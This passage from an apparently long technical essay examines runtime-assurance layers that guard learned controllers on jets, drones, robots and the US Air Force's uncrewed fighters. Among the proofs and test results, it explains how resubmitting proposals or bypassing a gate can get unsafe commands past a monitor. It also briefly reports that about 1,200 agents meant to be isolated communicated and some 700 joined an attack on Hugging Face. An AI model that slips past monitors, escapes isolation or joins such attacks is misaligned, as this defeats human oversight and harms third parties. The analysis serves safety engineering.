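The jet always follows a safe plan, because the stored plan is safe at the start and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. This holds whatever the learned controller or the backup controller proposes, which strongly supports premise 4, that a layer can keep its guarantee whatever commands come from above. The safety proof requires a safe initial plan and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one, and the monitor needs an accurate model of the jet to do this.

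The proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected everything, but the jet would then follow its first plan forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands leave a way to recover, if the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the monitor accepts every safe plan.

The method was tested on simulated F-16s that started in a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The compressed ACAS Xu networks served as the backup controller. The networks' designers had mainly considered two aircraft at a time, so larger groups were a demanding test. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

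| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but sent them all on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass much closer together and stay nearer to their direct routes. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic settled into something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

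Computing time limits this check. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the 2 seconds between decisions, and a plan for that many aircraft may well need to be longer. When a check does not finish in time, the aircraft continue with the stored plan, so a slow computer makes the system more cautious without reducing safety.

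Uncertainty makes the check harder because the monitor must then consider every state the machine could reach. In a separate simulation of seven small robots with noisy sensors or unpredictable disturbances, the check took about 2 milliseconds or less. The robots had far simpler dynamics than the F-16s.

Engineers can also keep the checks short by doing more work beforehand. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes how to derive quick switching tests from a barrier function. On a model of a microgrid, a small local electricity grid, the tests switched away from a neural network only shortly before a safety violation would have become unavoidable. They kept the modeled microgrid safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural network's inputs.

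### NASA's proof of the switching rule

All these guarantees fail if the switching logic itself contains a mistake. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a NASA tool to write the logic of Simplex as mathematics and prove a general rule about it in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. To apply the rule to the jet, an engineer has to prove three statements:

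- At the start, the jet is above the floor, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the learned controller in charge holds or the backup controller can recover the jet.
- Whatever the learned controller does between two checks, the jet stays above the floor, and at the end either the monitor's condition still holds or the backup controller can recover the jet.
- Once the backup controller takes over, it keeps the jet above the floor.

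If the learned controller can regain control, the engineer must also prove that the monitor's condition holds whenever the backup hands control back. The only fact about the learned controller that the engineer needs for these proofs is the worst it could do between two checks. Working that out requires knowing the controller's limits, such as its top speed, but not its inner workings.

In one of the examples, a drone follows another and brakes when it gets too close. Suppose the follower can be up to 10 m/s faster than the leader and brakes at 5 m/s², and a monitor checks the gap every second. The gap can shrink by 10 metres between checks and by another 10 during braking, so the threshold for braking must be 20 metres above the minimum gap. While working through the proof, Slagel and colleagues also found that they needed an upper limit on the time between checks, which would be 2 seconds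 with these numbers.

The switching formula printed in the paper gives a distance only 7.5 metres more than the minimum in this case, which would let the drones get too close. The formula is presumably a misprint, because a sound proof checker would not accept it for the model described. But the proof covers only the formula in the checker, and an engineer who copied the printed one into a drone would build an unsafe monitor.

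In a second example, two drones approach each other head-on and one moves aside. With a minimum separation of 50 metres, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², top speeds of 20 m/s and a check every half second, the manoeuvre has to begin when the drones are 270 metres apart. That is a lot of room in a city street, one of the places Slagel and colleagues have in mind. The distance is large because the rule assumes both drones are flying at top speed, even if they are not.

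### Simplex with neural networks on real machines

Proofs and simulations don't show how well the layer works on hardware. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes building it around neural networks on a pendulum and a small wheeled rover. On each machine, a program called a hypervisor divided one computer into two isolated parts. The network ran in one part, and the monitor, backup controller and motor control ran in the other. The network could therefore move the machine only through the monitor, which is one of Wan and colleagues' conditions for a guarantee of this kind.

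The pendulum was a pole that had to stay upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. The monitor calculated an index from the angles and their rates of change. An index of 0 meant perfect balance, and the backup controller should be able to recover from any state below 1. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only when it fell to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching.

The V-1's heading loop could have served as a backup controller of this sort. In the idealised example with a 15-degree limit, a suitable index would be

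(ψ² + *r*²)/225,

where ψ is the heading error in degrees and *r* the rate of turn in degrees per second. A learned controller could steer as long as the index stayed below 1. The fixed loop would then take over until the index was down to 0.1, when the nose would be within about 4.7 degrees of its course. The V-1 had the loop, but no monitor to decide when to use it.

In the run that Nesti and colleagues show, a strong push made the network lose control, the backup controller restored the balance, and the network resumed. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond, but the complete exchange with the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds that the control cycle allowed. The monitor could also switch to the backup if the network's output was late.

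The pendulum's monitor lacked part of the guarantee because it tested the current state rather than the predicted one. In principle, a single bad command could have carried the pole beyond recovery before the next check. The team left out the prediction to save computing time and relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable states. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

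The rover drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. Its backup controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and to 1 m/s closer in, and stopped the rover if it got closer still. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another run, the team doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved, but the speed limits slowed it near the walls and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

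In ordinary driving, only the emergency stop could have affected the network, because the network's own top speed was 1 m/s. The team made the side zones smaller than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger ones would have kept stopping the rover needlessly. Nesti and colleagues report individual runs but no failure rates, so their results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails.

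### Several backup controllers

A machine may need different backup controllers in different situations. Jäger and colleagues tested a pair of them on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of a planned path. They compared 24 settings of a simple steering rule and chose two as backups. The slower setting (target speed 1 m/s) could recover from more states, while the faster one (1.5 m/s) usually recovered sooner. The monitor accepted a command if either setting could recover the robot afterwards. During a recovery, it could start with the slower setting and switch to the faster one when that was safe.

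Before the robot drove, a laptop divided the possible states and path curvatures into small cells and calculated whether every path from each cell led back safely. For one setting, this took about 100 minutes. While driving, the monitor only had to look up the cells that matched the bends ahead. Decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

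To test the layer, the team reversed the steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 simulated runs per arrangement. The monitor, which predicted one control step ahead, kept the robot within a metre of its path in every run. With both settings available, the robot could drift slightly farther before the monitor took over, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 metres for the slower setting alone and 0.39 metres for the faster one.

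The simulation used the same equations as the calculation of the safe set, so it could not reveal errors in them. The real robot revealed some, because its wheels slipped and its motors took time to respond, which the equations ignored. The table gives the worst distance from the path in tests on circular tracks, again with deliberate steering faults.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Slower setting only | Faster setting only | Both settings |
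|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead had been enough in the idealised simulation, but on the real robot it allowed errors of around ten metres. Only the longest prediction kept every arrangement within the limit. With a half-second prediction, each setting was safe on its own, but the combination was unsafe because the monitor sometimes switched to the faster setting in the middle of a recovery. Adding a second backup controller can therefore reduce safety as well as increase freedom if the model that governs the switching is wrong.

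The team chose the longer prediction by experiment, so the proof no longer covers the resulting margin. They propose adding wheel slip and motor delay to the equations so they can calculate the margin instead.

After these tests, they put a neural network in charge, trained to imitate a person driving the robot. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the network drove three runs on an urban track and strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path. Apart from brief interventions at the start and end of the route, the backup controllers took over about once per run, for about a second. The network drove well enough that the fixed layer rarely had to intervene, so the earlier test with reversed steering was a harder test of the layer.

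## When a learned controller can be replaced without a new safety proof

Developers update neural networks much faster than anyone could repeat the safety approval of a whole aircraft. If the guarantee belongs to the fixed layer alone, as premise 4 says, they can install a new network without repeating that approval. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the industry standard for runtime assurance, already lets manufacturers upgrade the unproved function after certification. Its stated aim is to "minimize" later changes to the approval, so some may still be needed.

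### The separation theorem

Wan and colleagues prove when a learned controller can be replaced without a new safety proof. Their theorem covers a layer that lists the permitted actions before each decision. If the learned controller's proposal is on the list, the machine carries it out. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. An action counts as safe if it keeps the machine within its limits and leaves the backup able to recover it. The safety guarantee holds for every possible learned controller, provided that the list very rarely contains even one unsafe action, the backup is sound, and no command can reach the machine by another route.

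In symbols, let *x*ₜ be the machine's true state at decision *t*, *S*(*x*ₜ) the set of actions that are safe in that state, and *L*ₜ the layer's list. The list fails if any part of *L*ₜ lies outside *S*(*x*ₜ). Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability of such a failure, and η an upper limit on the probability that the proof behind the backup does not apply. Then, for any controller *G*,

P(the machine breaks a limit under *G*) ≤ Σ αₜ + η,

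where the sum runs over all the decisions. *G* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound stays the same if somebody replaces the controller, even in mid-flight.

The machine can carry out a proposal only if it is on the list, so if it carries out an unsafe one, the list has failed. Conversely, a hostile controller with access to the true state could pick an unsafe action whenever the list contains one, which would turn every failure of the list into an unsafe action. The probability that the list fails is therefore exactly the worst-case probability, over all controllers, that the machine carries out an unsafe proposal. A layer that cannot limit this probability cannot limit the risk of unsafe proposals for every controller. It may still be safe in practice, since an action that nobody can prove safe may be harmless.

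The learned controller still determines how well the machine performs. If a network proposed only dives, such a layer would keep the aircraft safe, but the network would be useless because the backup would do all the flying.

### How repeated proposals defeat a monitor

Many monitors do not draw up a list. They test one proposal at a time, and the test is sometimes wrong. Suppose that a monitor wrongly passes any given unsafe proposal 5 per cent of the time. That sounds like a 5 per cent risk, but a planning program may generate dozens of candidates, submit them in turn and carry out the first one that passes. If all of them are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

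1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 for 10 proposals, and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92 for 50.

The controller need not be hostile for this to happen. It only has to keep trying.

The risk depends heavily on how often the monitor's errors coincide across proposals. If it makes the same error on every proposal, for example because one bad sensor reading affects them all, then either all of them pass or none does, and the risk stays at 5 per cent. The risk is highest when the errors never coincide, because each new proposal then adds its full 5 per cent.

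| Unsafe proposals | Errors always coincide | Errors independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The example also assumes that every proposal is unsafe. If only some are, the risk depends on the controller. Suppose the monitor passes every safe proposal, its errors are independent, and the controller can retry until a proposal passes. If half of the controller's proposals are safe, about 5 per cent of the accepted ones are unsafe, but that share rises to 83 per cent if only one proposal in a hundred is safe. The monitor is identical in both cases, so anyone who replaces the controller has to recalculate the risk.

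In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programs written by language models. They accepted programs that passed a limited set of tests, then ran a larger, hidden set on them. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger one even with unlimited retries. The paper names a proof checker as the exception, because it never passes a wrong proof and so retrying against it does no harm.

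Checking each proposal several times and taking a majority vote can let through more wrong answers than a single check if the checks share their errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of wrong answers pass a check three times out of four, and the rest pass one time in twenty. A single check passes 47 per cent of wrong answers. A majority vote over a very large number of checks passes 60 per cent, because it accepts every answer that tends to pass most of the checks. With the example's mix of right and wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56 to 50 per cent.

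A stricter test helps if the layer also limits the number of tries. With at most ten proposals per decision and a false-pass rate of 0.5 per cent for each, the chance that an unsafe command passes during a decision cannot exceed 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent. However, a stricter test usually rejects more safe commands too.

### A check that adds no risk of its own

Wan and colleagues use a safety check that involves no random numbers. Their layer first estimates a region that should contain the machine's true state, then permits only the actions that are safe at every point in that region.

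The jet from the earlier examples is sinking at 60 m/s and needs 90 metres to pull up. Its altimeter reads 130 metres above the floor and may be wrong by up to 15, so the region of possible heights runs from 115 to 145 metres. Sinking for another half second would use 30 metres and require 120 in all. That would be safe at 145 metres but not at 115, so the layer rejects it. Sinking for another quarter of a second would require only 105 metres, which is safe throughout the region, so the layer allows it. Proposing either action repeatedly would not change the layer's decision.

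The general bound is now

P(the machine breaks a limit) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η,

where Γ is the probability that the true state leaves the estimated region at any time in the flight, and εₜ is the probability that the check goes wrong at decision *t*. A monitor that judges commands by simulating a random sample of possible futures has an εₜ above zero. At ten decisions a second, an hour's flight has 36,000 of them, so even a one-in-a-million error at each adds 3.6 per cent to the bound. A correctly programmed deterministic check makes every εₜ zero, leaving Γ + η. All the statistical risk then lies in estimating the state, apart from whatever remains in the design proof.

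Making the monitor deterministic is not enough. The monitor in the counterexample could compare each sensor reading with a fixed threshold and still let 40 per cent through, because it limits the error of each reading separately. The region has to cover all the readings at once. If each of the twelve quantities in a rigid aircraft's state has its own 95 per cent range, and the errors are independent, all twelve true values fall within their ranges only 54 per cent of the time.

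Shields and barrier-function filters certify a set of actions, so they meet this part of the theorem when their sensors measure the full state and their models are correct. Black-Box Simplex checks one plan at a time, but if its model and sensor readings are exact, it never accepts an unsafe plan, however many plans the controller submits.

### Replacements that do need new safety work

The estimated region must be valid whichever controller is active. This is plausible for the jet's altimeter because its errors come mostly from the instrument, but much less plausible when the region has to contain other people.

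*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Engineers can record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and choose a radius that covers, say, 95 per cent of cases. This technique, called conformal prediction, assumes that future pedestrians will behave like the recorded ones. But people who step out in front of a slow car may hesitate in front of one that accelerates hard, so a new controller can change the behaviour that the radius was supposed to cover.

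Their remedy is to calculate how far a change in driving could shift the pedestrian's path and to widen the radius by that amount. If 1.5 metres was enough for the old controller and the change could shift the path by at most 0.4 metres, the new radius is 1.9 metres. Engineers must know a limit on how strongly pedestrians react and must repeat the calculation for each new controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies similar corrections to barrier-function controllers, where a threshold calibrated under one controller is also not directly valid for the next.

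*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how far a new controller's choices may depart from those of a known safe one. It calibrates that limit on the safe controller's data, so the guarantee covers the controller that engineers finally choose, not just each candidate separately. The limit may need recalibrating if the conditions around the machine change. These methods are useful, but their guarantees are weaker than separation because each covers only a particular new controller.

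It also matters whether the replaced component is above or below the layer. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) tested one safety filter on a four-legged robot with learned planners, hand-written planners and human drivers above it, including a driver who deliberately steered at obstacles. They report that the filter kept the robot safe without retuning. This is good practical evidence that controllers can be interchangeable, although the filter contains a neural network and so is not a fixed-logic layer.

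They also changed the underlying walking controller, which altered how the robot responded to the filter's commands, so the filter had to estimate the mismatch as the robot moved and adjust its margins. Similarly, the proof for the V-1's heading loop holds for any course a new launch crew sets, but a slower rudder motor would add delay, and with enough delay the nose would never settle.

A new controller may also operate the aircraft in conditions the old one never reached. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the aviation standard requires a working monitor and a suitable backup at every operating point. If a new network can fly faster than the backup can handle, engineers must either forbid those speeds or build and verify another backup.

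Even a sound filter meets only part of the requirements for approving an aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network behind a barrier-function filter could meet two difficult criteria in the US military's airworthiness rules. The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, and engineers must still verify some properties of the network, though simpler ones than before. For the criterion about hazards, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. If the constraints deal with collisions but not fuel, engineers must assess a new network's fuel use separately.

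### No way round the layer

On the V-1, the compass and the clock could affect the rudder only through the main gyro, because the metal linkages and air tubes gave them no other route. The elevators had a second input, the distance counter's dive lever. The designers intended this, but it would be a flaw in a safety layer, because a proof about the pitch loop stops applying when the lever moves.

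If a learned controller bypasses the fixed layer in 1 per cent of decisions, and a tenth of the commands it sends that way are unsafe, the machine will carry out an unsafe command about once in a thousand decisions, or every 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. No proof about the layer can reduce that figure, because these commands don't pass through it.

A bypass can also be a rule inside the layer. Wan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A network that always reports high confidence would then never be checked. But the controller can safely submit a shortlist of actions, as long as the layer only removes items from it.

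In software, the operating system has to provide the separation that the V-1's hardware provided. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how hired attackers broke into an uncrewed Boeing helicopter in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt its mission software on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that a program cannot change anything outside its permissions. According to *HACMS*, a case study by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the attackers began the next test with control of the camera software but could not get from there into any other system, even in flight with two test pilots on board.

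DARPA calls this confinement mathematically guaranteed, but Klein and colleagues write that the argument depends on the final compiled program enforcing the boundaries, and that they have no formal proof of the whole system's security. The camera software also did not need to steer. A learned controller does, so it must have a channel to the layer, and a malformed message on that channel could corrupt the monitor. DARPA attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that read incoming data, so the layer's parser needs to be verified too.

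A layer that nobody can bypass may still act too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety methods for controllers that plan with a learned model of the world, requires designers to establish separately that the observations are trustworthy, that the layer has authority to intervene, and that it responds fast enough for the physical hazard. A larger network that shares a processor with the layer could slow it down even if the network never sends a forbidden command.

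The theorem also assumes a single gate. If one gate guards the throttle and another the elevators, each might pass a command that is harmless alone but could stall the aircraft when combined with the other. Wan and colleagues say they would have to redo their risk accounting for several gates. This is a problem for software agents, which may act through files, accounts and network services as well as through the channel their designers intended.

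Designers also cannot assume that an agent is isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Whether the no-bypass condition still holds after a replacement therefore depends on how it was established. A proof that no other route exists applies to any controller, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But if the only evidence is that the old controller failed to find another route in testing, a more capable controller may still find one.

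## Fixed layers on aircraft flown by learned controllers

In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for two uncrewed fighters, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (prototypes YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A), before choosing the software that will fly their missions. It plans to buy at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes separate contracts for the mission software. Six companies can compete to supply it, and three of them are funded for the first round. The Air Force intends to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can also buy licences from any of the six over the next six years.

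Buying aircraft this way makes sense only if engineers can replace the controller without approving the whole aircraft again. The programme, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), is therefore a large investment that relies on premise 4 being true.

### Flight software and mission software

The CCA programme relies on a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which divides the software in two. According to *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a U.S. Air Force briefing on the standard, the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the "flight autonomy" and a separate company supplies the "mission autonomy".

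In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, described the flight software as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". The mission software acts as the pilot. When a human operator orders a take-off, the mission software passes the command to the flight software, which operates the aircraft.

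This is the command-following arrangement. Mission software has a role similar to that of the V-1's launch crew, except that it can send new commands throughout the flight, as Pickering proposed in 1945 for a V-1 steered by radio.

In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's program Hivemind, then switched in midair to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which completed the same test points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Earlier that month, a YFQ-42A had flown under Collins Aerospace's Sidekick. Northrop Grumman has made a similar switch on its Talon IQ aircraft, from Hivemind back to its own software, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

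The switch showed that two companies' controllers can use the same connection to the same aircraft. It was a weaker test of safety, because the flight software may never have had to block a dangerous command. Helfrich reported that Hivemind had performed as expected and Lattice flew the same test points.

Sources also differ slightly on what the standard achieves. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) says the Air Force can update mission software without affecting airworthiness. The briefing says only that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect, which is easier to defend because some replacements need new safety work.

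It is also unclear which of the mission software's commands the flight software can reject. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the aircraft, said his team treats the mission software like a student pilot. It first has to show that it can fly, stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. If the flight software guaranteed these things, the team would have less reason to test the mission software for them. The Air Force apparently expects the mission software, which is the replaceable part, to help keep the aircraft safe.

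The flight software must also be correct. An autopilot fault caused the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026, and better mission software would not have removed that fault.

### How much of the software is learned

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Hivemind and Sidekick as artificial intelligence that can learn to fly different aircraft, but doesn't specify which parts were trained and which parts engineers wrote. "AI pilot" could describe a neural network, a large set of hand-written tactics or a mixture of the two.

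Circumstantial evidence suggests some learning. Shield AI was one of four developers whose agents flew on the X-62A, a modified F-16, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. General Atomics has also flown learned controllers on the Avenger, the uncrewed jet on which it based the YFQ-42A. Shephard Media's *General Atomics flies UAS missions with AI pilots* describes three missions with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In one, an agent steered a real Avenger around threats. In another, agents controlled a real Avenger and a simulated one as they chased a target together.

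Both companies can therefore put a learned controller on a real jet. But General Atomics flew its own agents on the Avenger, while Collins supplied the YFQ-42A's mission software in February. Shield AI may also have built Hivemind differently from its X-62A agent. The CCA flights are good evidence that replaceable software can sit above a command-following layer, but they may not show that a learned controller can.

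### The uncrewed fighters up to December 2026

The tests became more demanding in the second half of 2026. In July, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force emphasised that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical directions and the aircraft's software carried them out. The pilot adds a third level of command above the mission software, which in turn commands the flight software.

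Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation on 26 October, a date given by Shield AI (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The aircraft also practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Formation flying makes the flight software's task harder to specify. An aircraft can avoid the ground using its own height and speed, but to avoid its neighbours it also has to know where they are and how they might move.

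Stassis also reports that a YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay by 1 December. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* describes four of the aircraft taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A provides firmer evidence, because its agents were certainly learned and its fixed layer could take control from them. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used this two-seat jet for more than two decades to test different flight control schemes. The jet's designers had to assume that any of these schemes might fail.

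Their answer was a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current describes what happens when the jet approaches one of them:

1. The system disengages the experimental controller.
2. It stabilises the aircraft.
3. It transfers control to a human safety pilot.

In 2022, engineers gave the X-62A more computing power so that it could run machine-learning models. They left the safety trips unchanged.

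The system has to act before the jet reaches a limit, for the same reason that the diving jet in the earlier example had to pull up well above its floor. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot with the AI agents. He said that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better", so the margin has to cover those first moments.

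The learned agents came from two projects and made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) project fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Those from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution practised close dogfighting, also against simulated opponents. Engineers could switch between the two projects' agents in minutes.

The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, in which they were rewarded for each good action. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations initially had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and the team added one before the live flights.

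That omission is a good argument for an overriding layer. An agent that isn't penalized for turns that would break the wings has no incentive to avoid them, and may win more often by making them. A load limit can prevent such turns whatever the agent has learned, and it requires only one measurement and one threshold. Premise 5 concerns this kind of danger.

In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision. Limits on the X-62A's speed, attitude and load could not have prevented a collision, because two aircraft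 can collide while each stays within such limits. The gradual build-up and the human pilots in both jets were therefore important protections too.

### Changing the agents between flights

Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. On a conventional programme, each change to such software could take weeks to check.

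An official on AFRL's project said the design of the safety trips let the team fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". The trips were separate from the controller in practice, since the engineers kept replacing the controller and relied on the same trips each time.

The safety trips fall short of the separation theorem in one respect, because the theorem requires proof that the layer almost never permits an unsafe action, and confidence in the trips came largely from experience. That experience was long, but it came from controllers that had not learned to win dogfights. A new agent could combine speed, angle and load in ways none of them had tried.

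### Why the test pilots called the risk low

Gray said that every flight test with the agents was "low risk", which he explained means no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. His confidence was in the safety trips, which he said protect the aircraft "very, very well", and not in the agents, which he called "completely unproven robots".

The rating of low risk before the first flight had to rest on the fixed layer and the safety pilot, because the agents' own record could not have justified it. Even 21 flights without an accident would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident rate of up to 13 per cent per flight.

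The comparison with ordinary flying also sets a fairly modest standard for dogfights, which Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, called "inherently very dangerous". He cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16 and F/A-18 aircraft over the past few decades.

According to Kohler, no pilot used the safety switch during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager said that the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to them. Both statements concern the pilots' decisions and leave open how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent, which would be more useful to know. Many trips followed by safe recoveries would be strong evidence that the layer works, while no trips would mean that the agents flew well and the layer went largely untested. The Air Force has classified the outcomes of the dogfights.

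The Aviationist (2026) describes a later project on the aircraft, in which students at the school helped develop an agent for evading missiles. Training took hours and used billions of simulated missions. The project also tested new algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could give a warning while the jet was still far from its limits. However, a mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, and an agent can be wrong even when it behaves exactly as it did in simulation.

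### A ground-collision system with 12 pilots to its credit

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, has a much longer operational record. It repeatedly checks whether the jet could still clear the ground if it began to recover now.

The system combines the jet's position with a stored digital map of terrain heights. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and compares that path with the terrain ahead. While the path clears the ground by a set margin, the pilot keeps control. When waiting longer would use up the margin, the system flies the recovery itself.

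A simplified example shows how late it can act. Suppose a jet is flying level at 200 m/s towards a ridge whose top is 150 metres above it, and the required margin is 30 metres. The jet has to gain *H* = 180 metres. If the pull-up gives it an upward acceleration *a* of 40 m/s², and its forward speed *v* stays roughly constant, it must begin at a distance of

*v*·√(2*H*/*a*) = 200 × √(360/40) = 600 m.

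The system can therefore wait until the ridge is only 3 seconds away. A reaction delay of half a second would add 100 metres.

The system is designed to wait that long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and pulling up at twice the distance would interrupt many safe approaches. Pilots who found it a nuisance might stop using it.

Auto GCAS can look up a hill on a map instead of detecting it as the jet approaches, but this requires a measurement of position, which the V-1 lacked. The map must also be accurate. If the ridge in the example were 50 metres higher than the map showed, the jet would follow its planned recovery exactly and hit the slope 20 metres below the top.

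AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to the same page, 75 per cent of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of those accidents. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The F-35 received the system in 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade it on the F-16 was continuing that spring.

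These rescues are excellent evidence that a fixed layer can take control from an unproved controller at the last moment and save the aircraft. But the controllers were human pilots, so the rescues don't test the method on learned controllers. The recovery calculation is the same for both, although they differ in how often, and in what ways, they put the aircraft in need of rescue.

A pilot normally wants to stay well clear of the ground and needs the system only after passing out or losing track of the terrain. An agent rewarded for flying low might learn to stay just above the point at which the system acts, since its training may not discourage this. It could then test the map and the margins more often in a week than a pilot does in a career, so an error that almost never matters with human pilots might matter quite soon.

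### What ASTM F3269 asks of a fixed layer

The industry standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, uses Auto GCAS as one of its examples. The standard defines what a layer must achieve and leaves the design to the engineers. Nagarajan and colleagues, who described its second edition while a committee was still voting on it, stress that the standard is a way to make an operation safe with a complex controller that nobody has certified, not a way to certify the controller.

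Besides a working monitor and a suitable backup at every operating point, the draft they describe has several requirements.

- **Equal assurance.** Engineers first work out how much evidence of safety the controller's job would normally require. The monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet that level. If the job requires the highest level, A, a network may do it without level A evidence, but the layer around it needs that evidence in full.
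- **Checked inputs.** The layer may not directly use data from an unproved source. Another trusted component must first check the data for consistency. A message from a learned controller falls under this rule, and so does a reading from an unproved sensor.
- **One clear choice.** If several monitors recommend different backups, a priority rule must produce a single decision.

The backup may perform worse than the learned controller, but the learned controller may fly only in conditions that both the monitor and the backup cover. If a network can fly at 50 to 150 m/s, the monitor works from 50 to 140 m/s and the backup works from 60 to 150 m/s, the network may fly only between 60 and 140 m/s.

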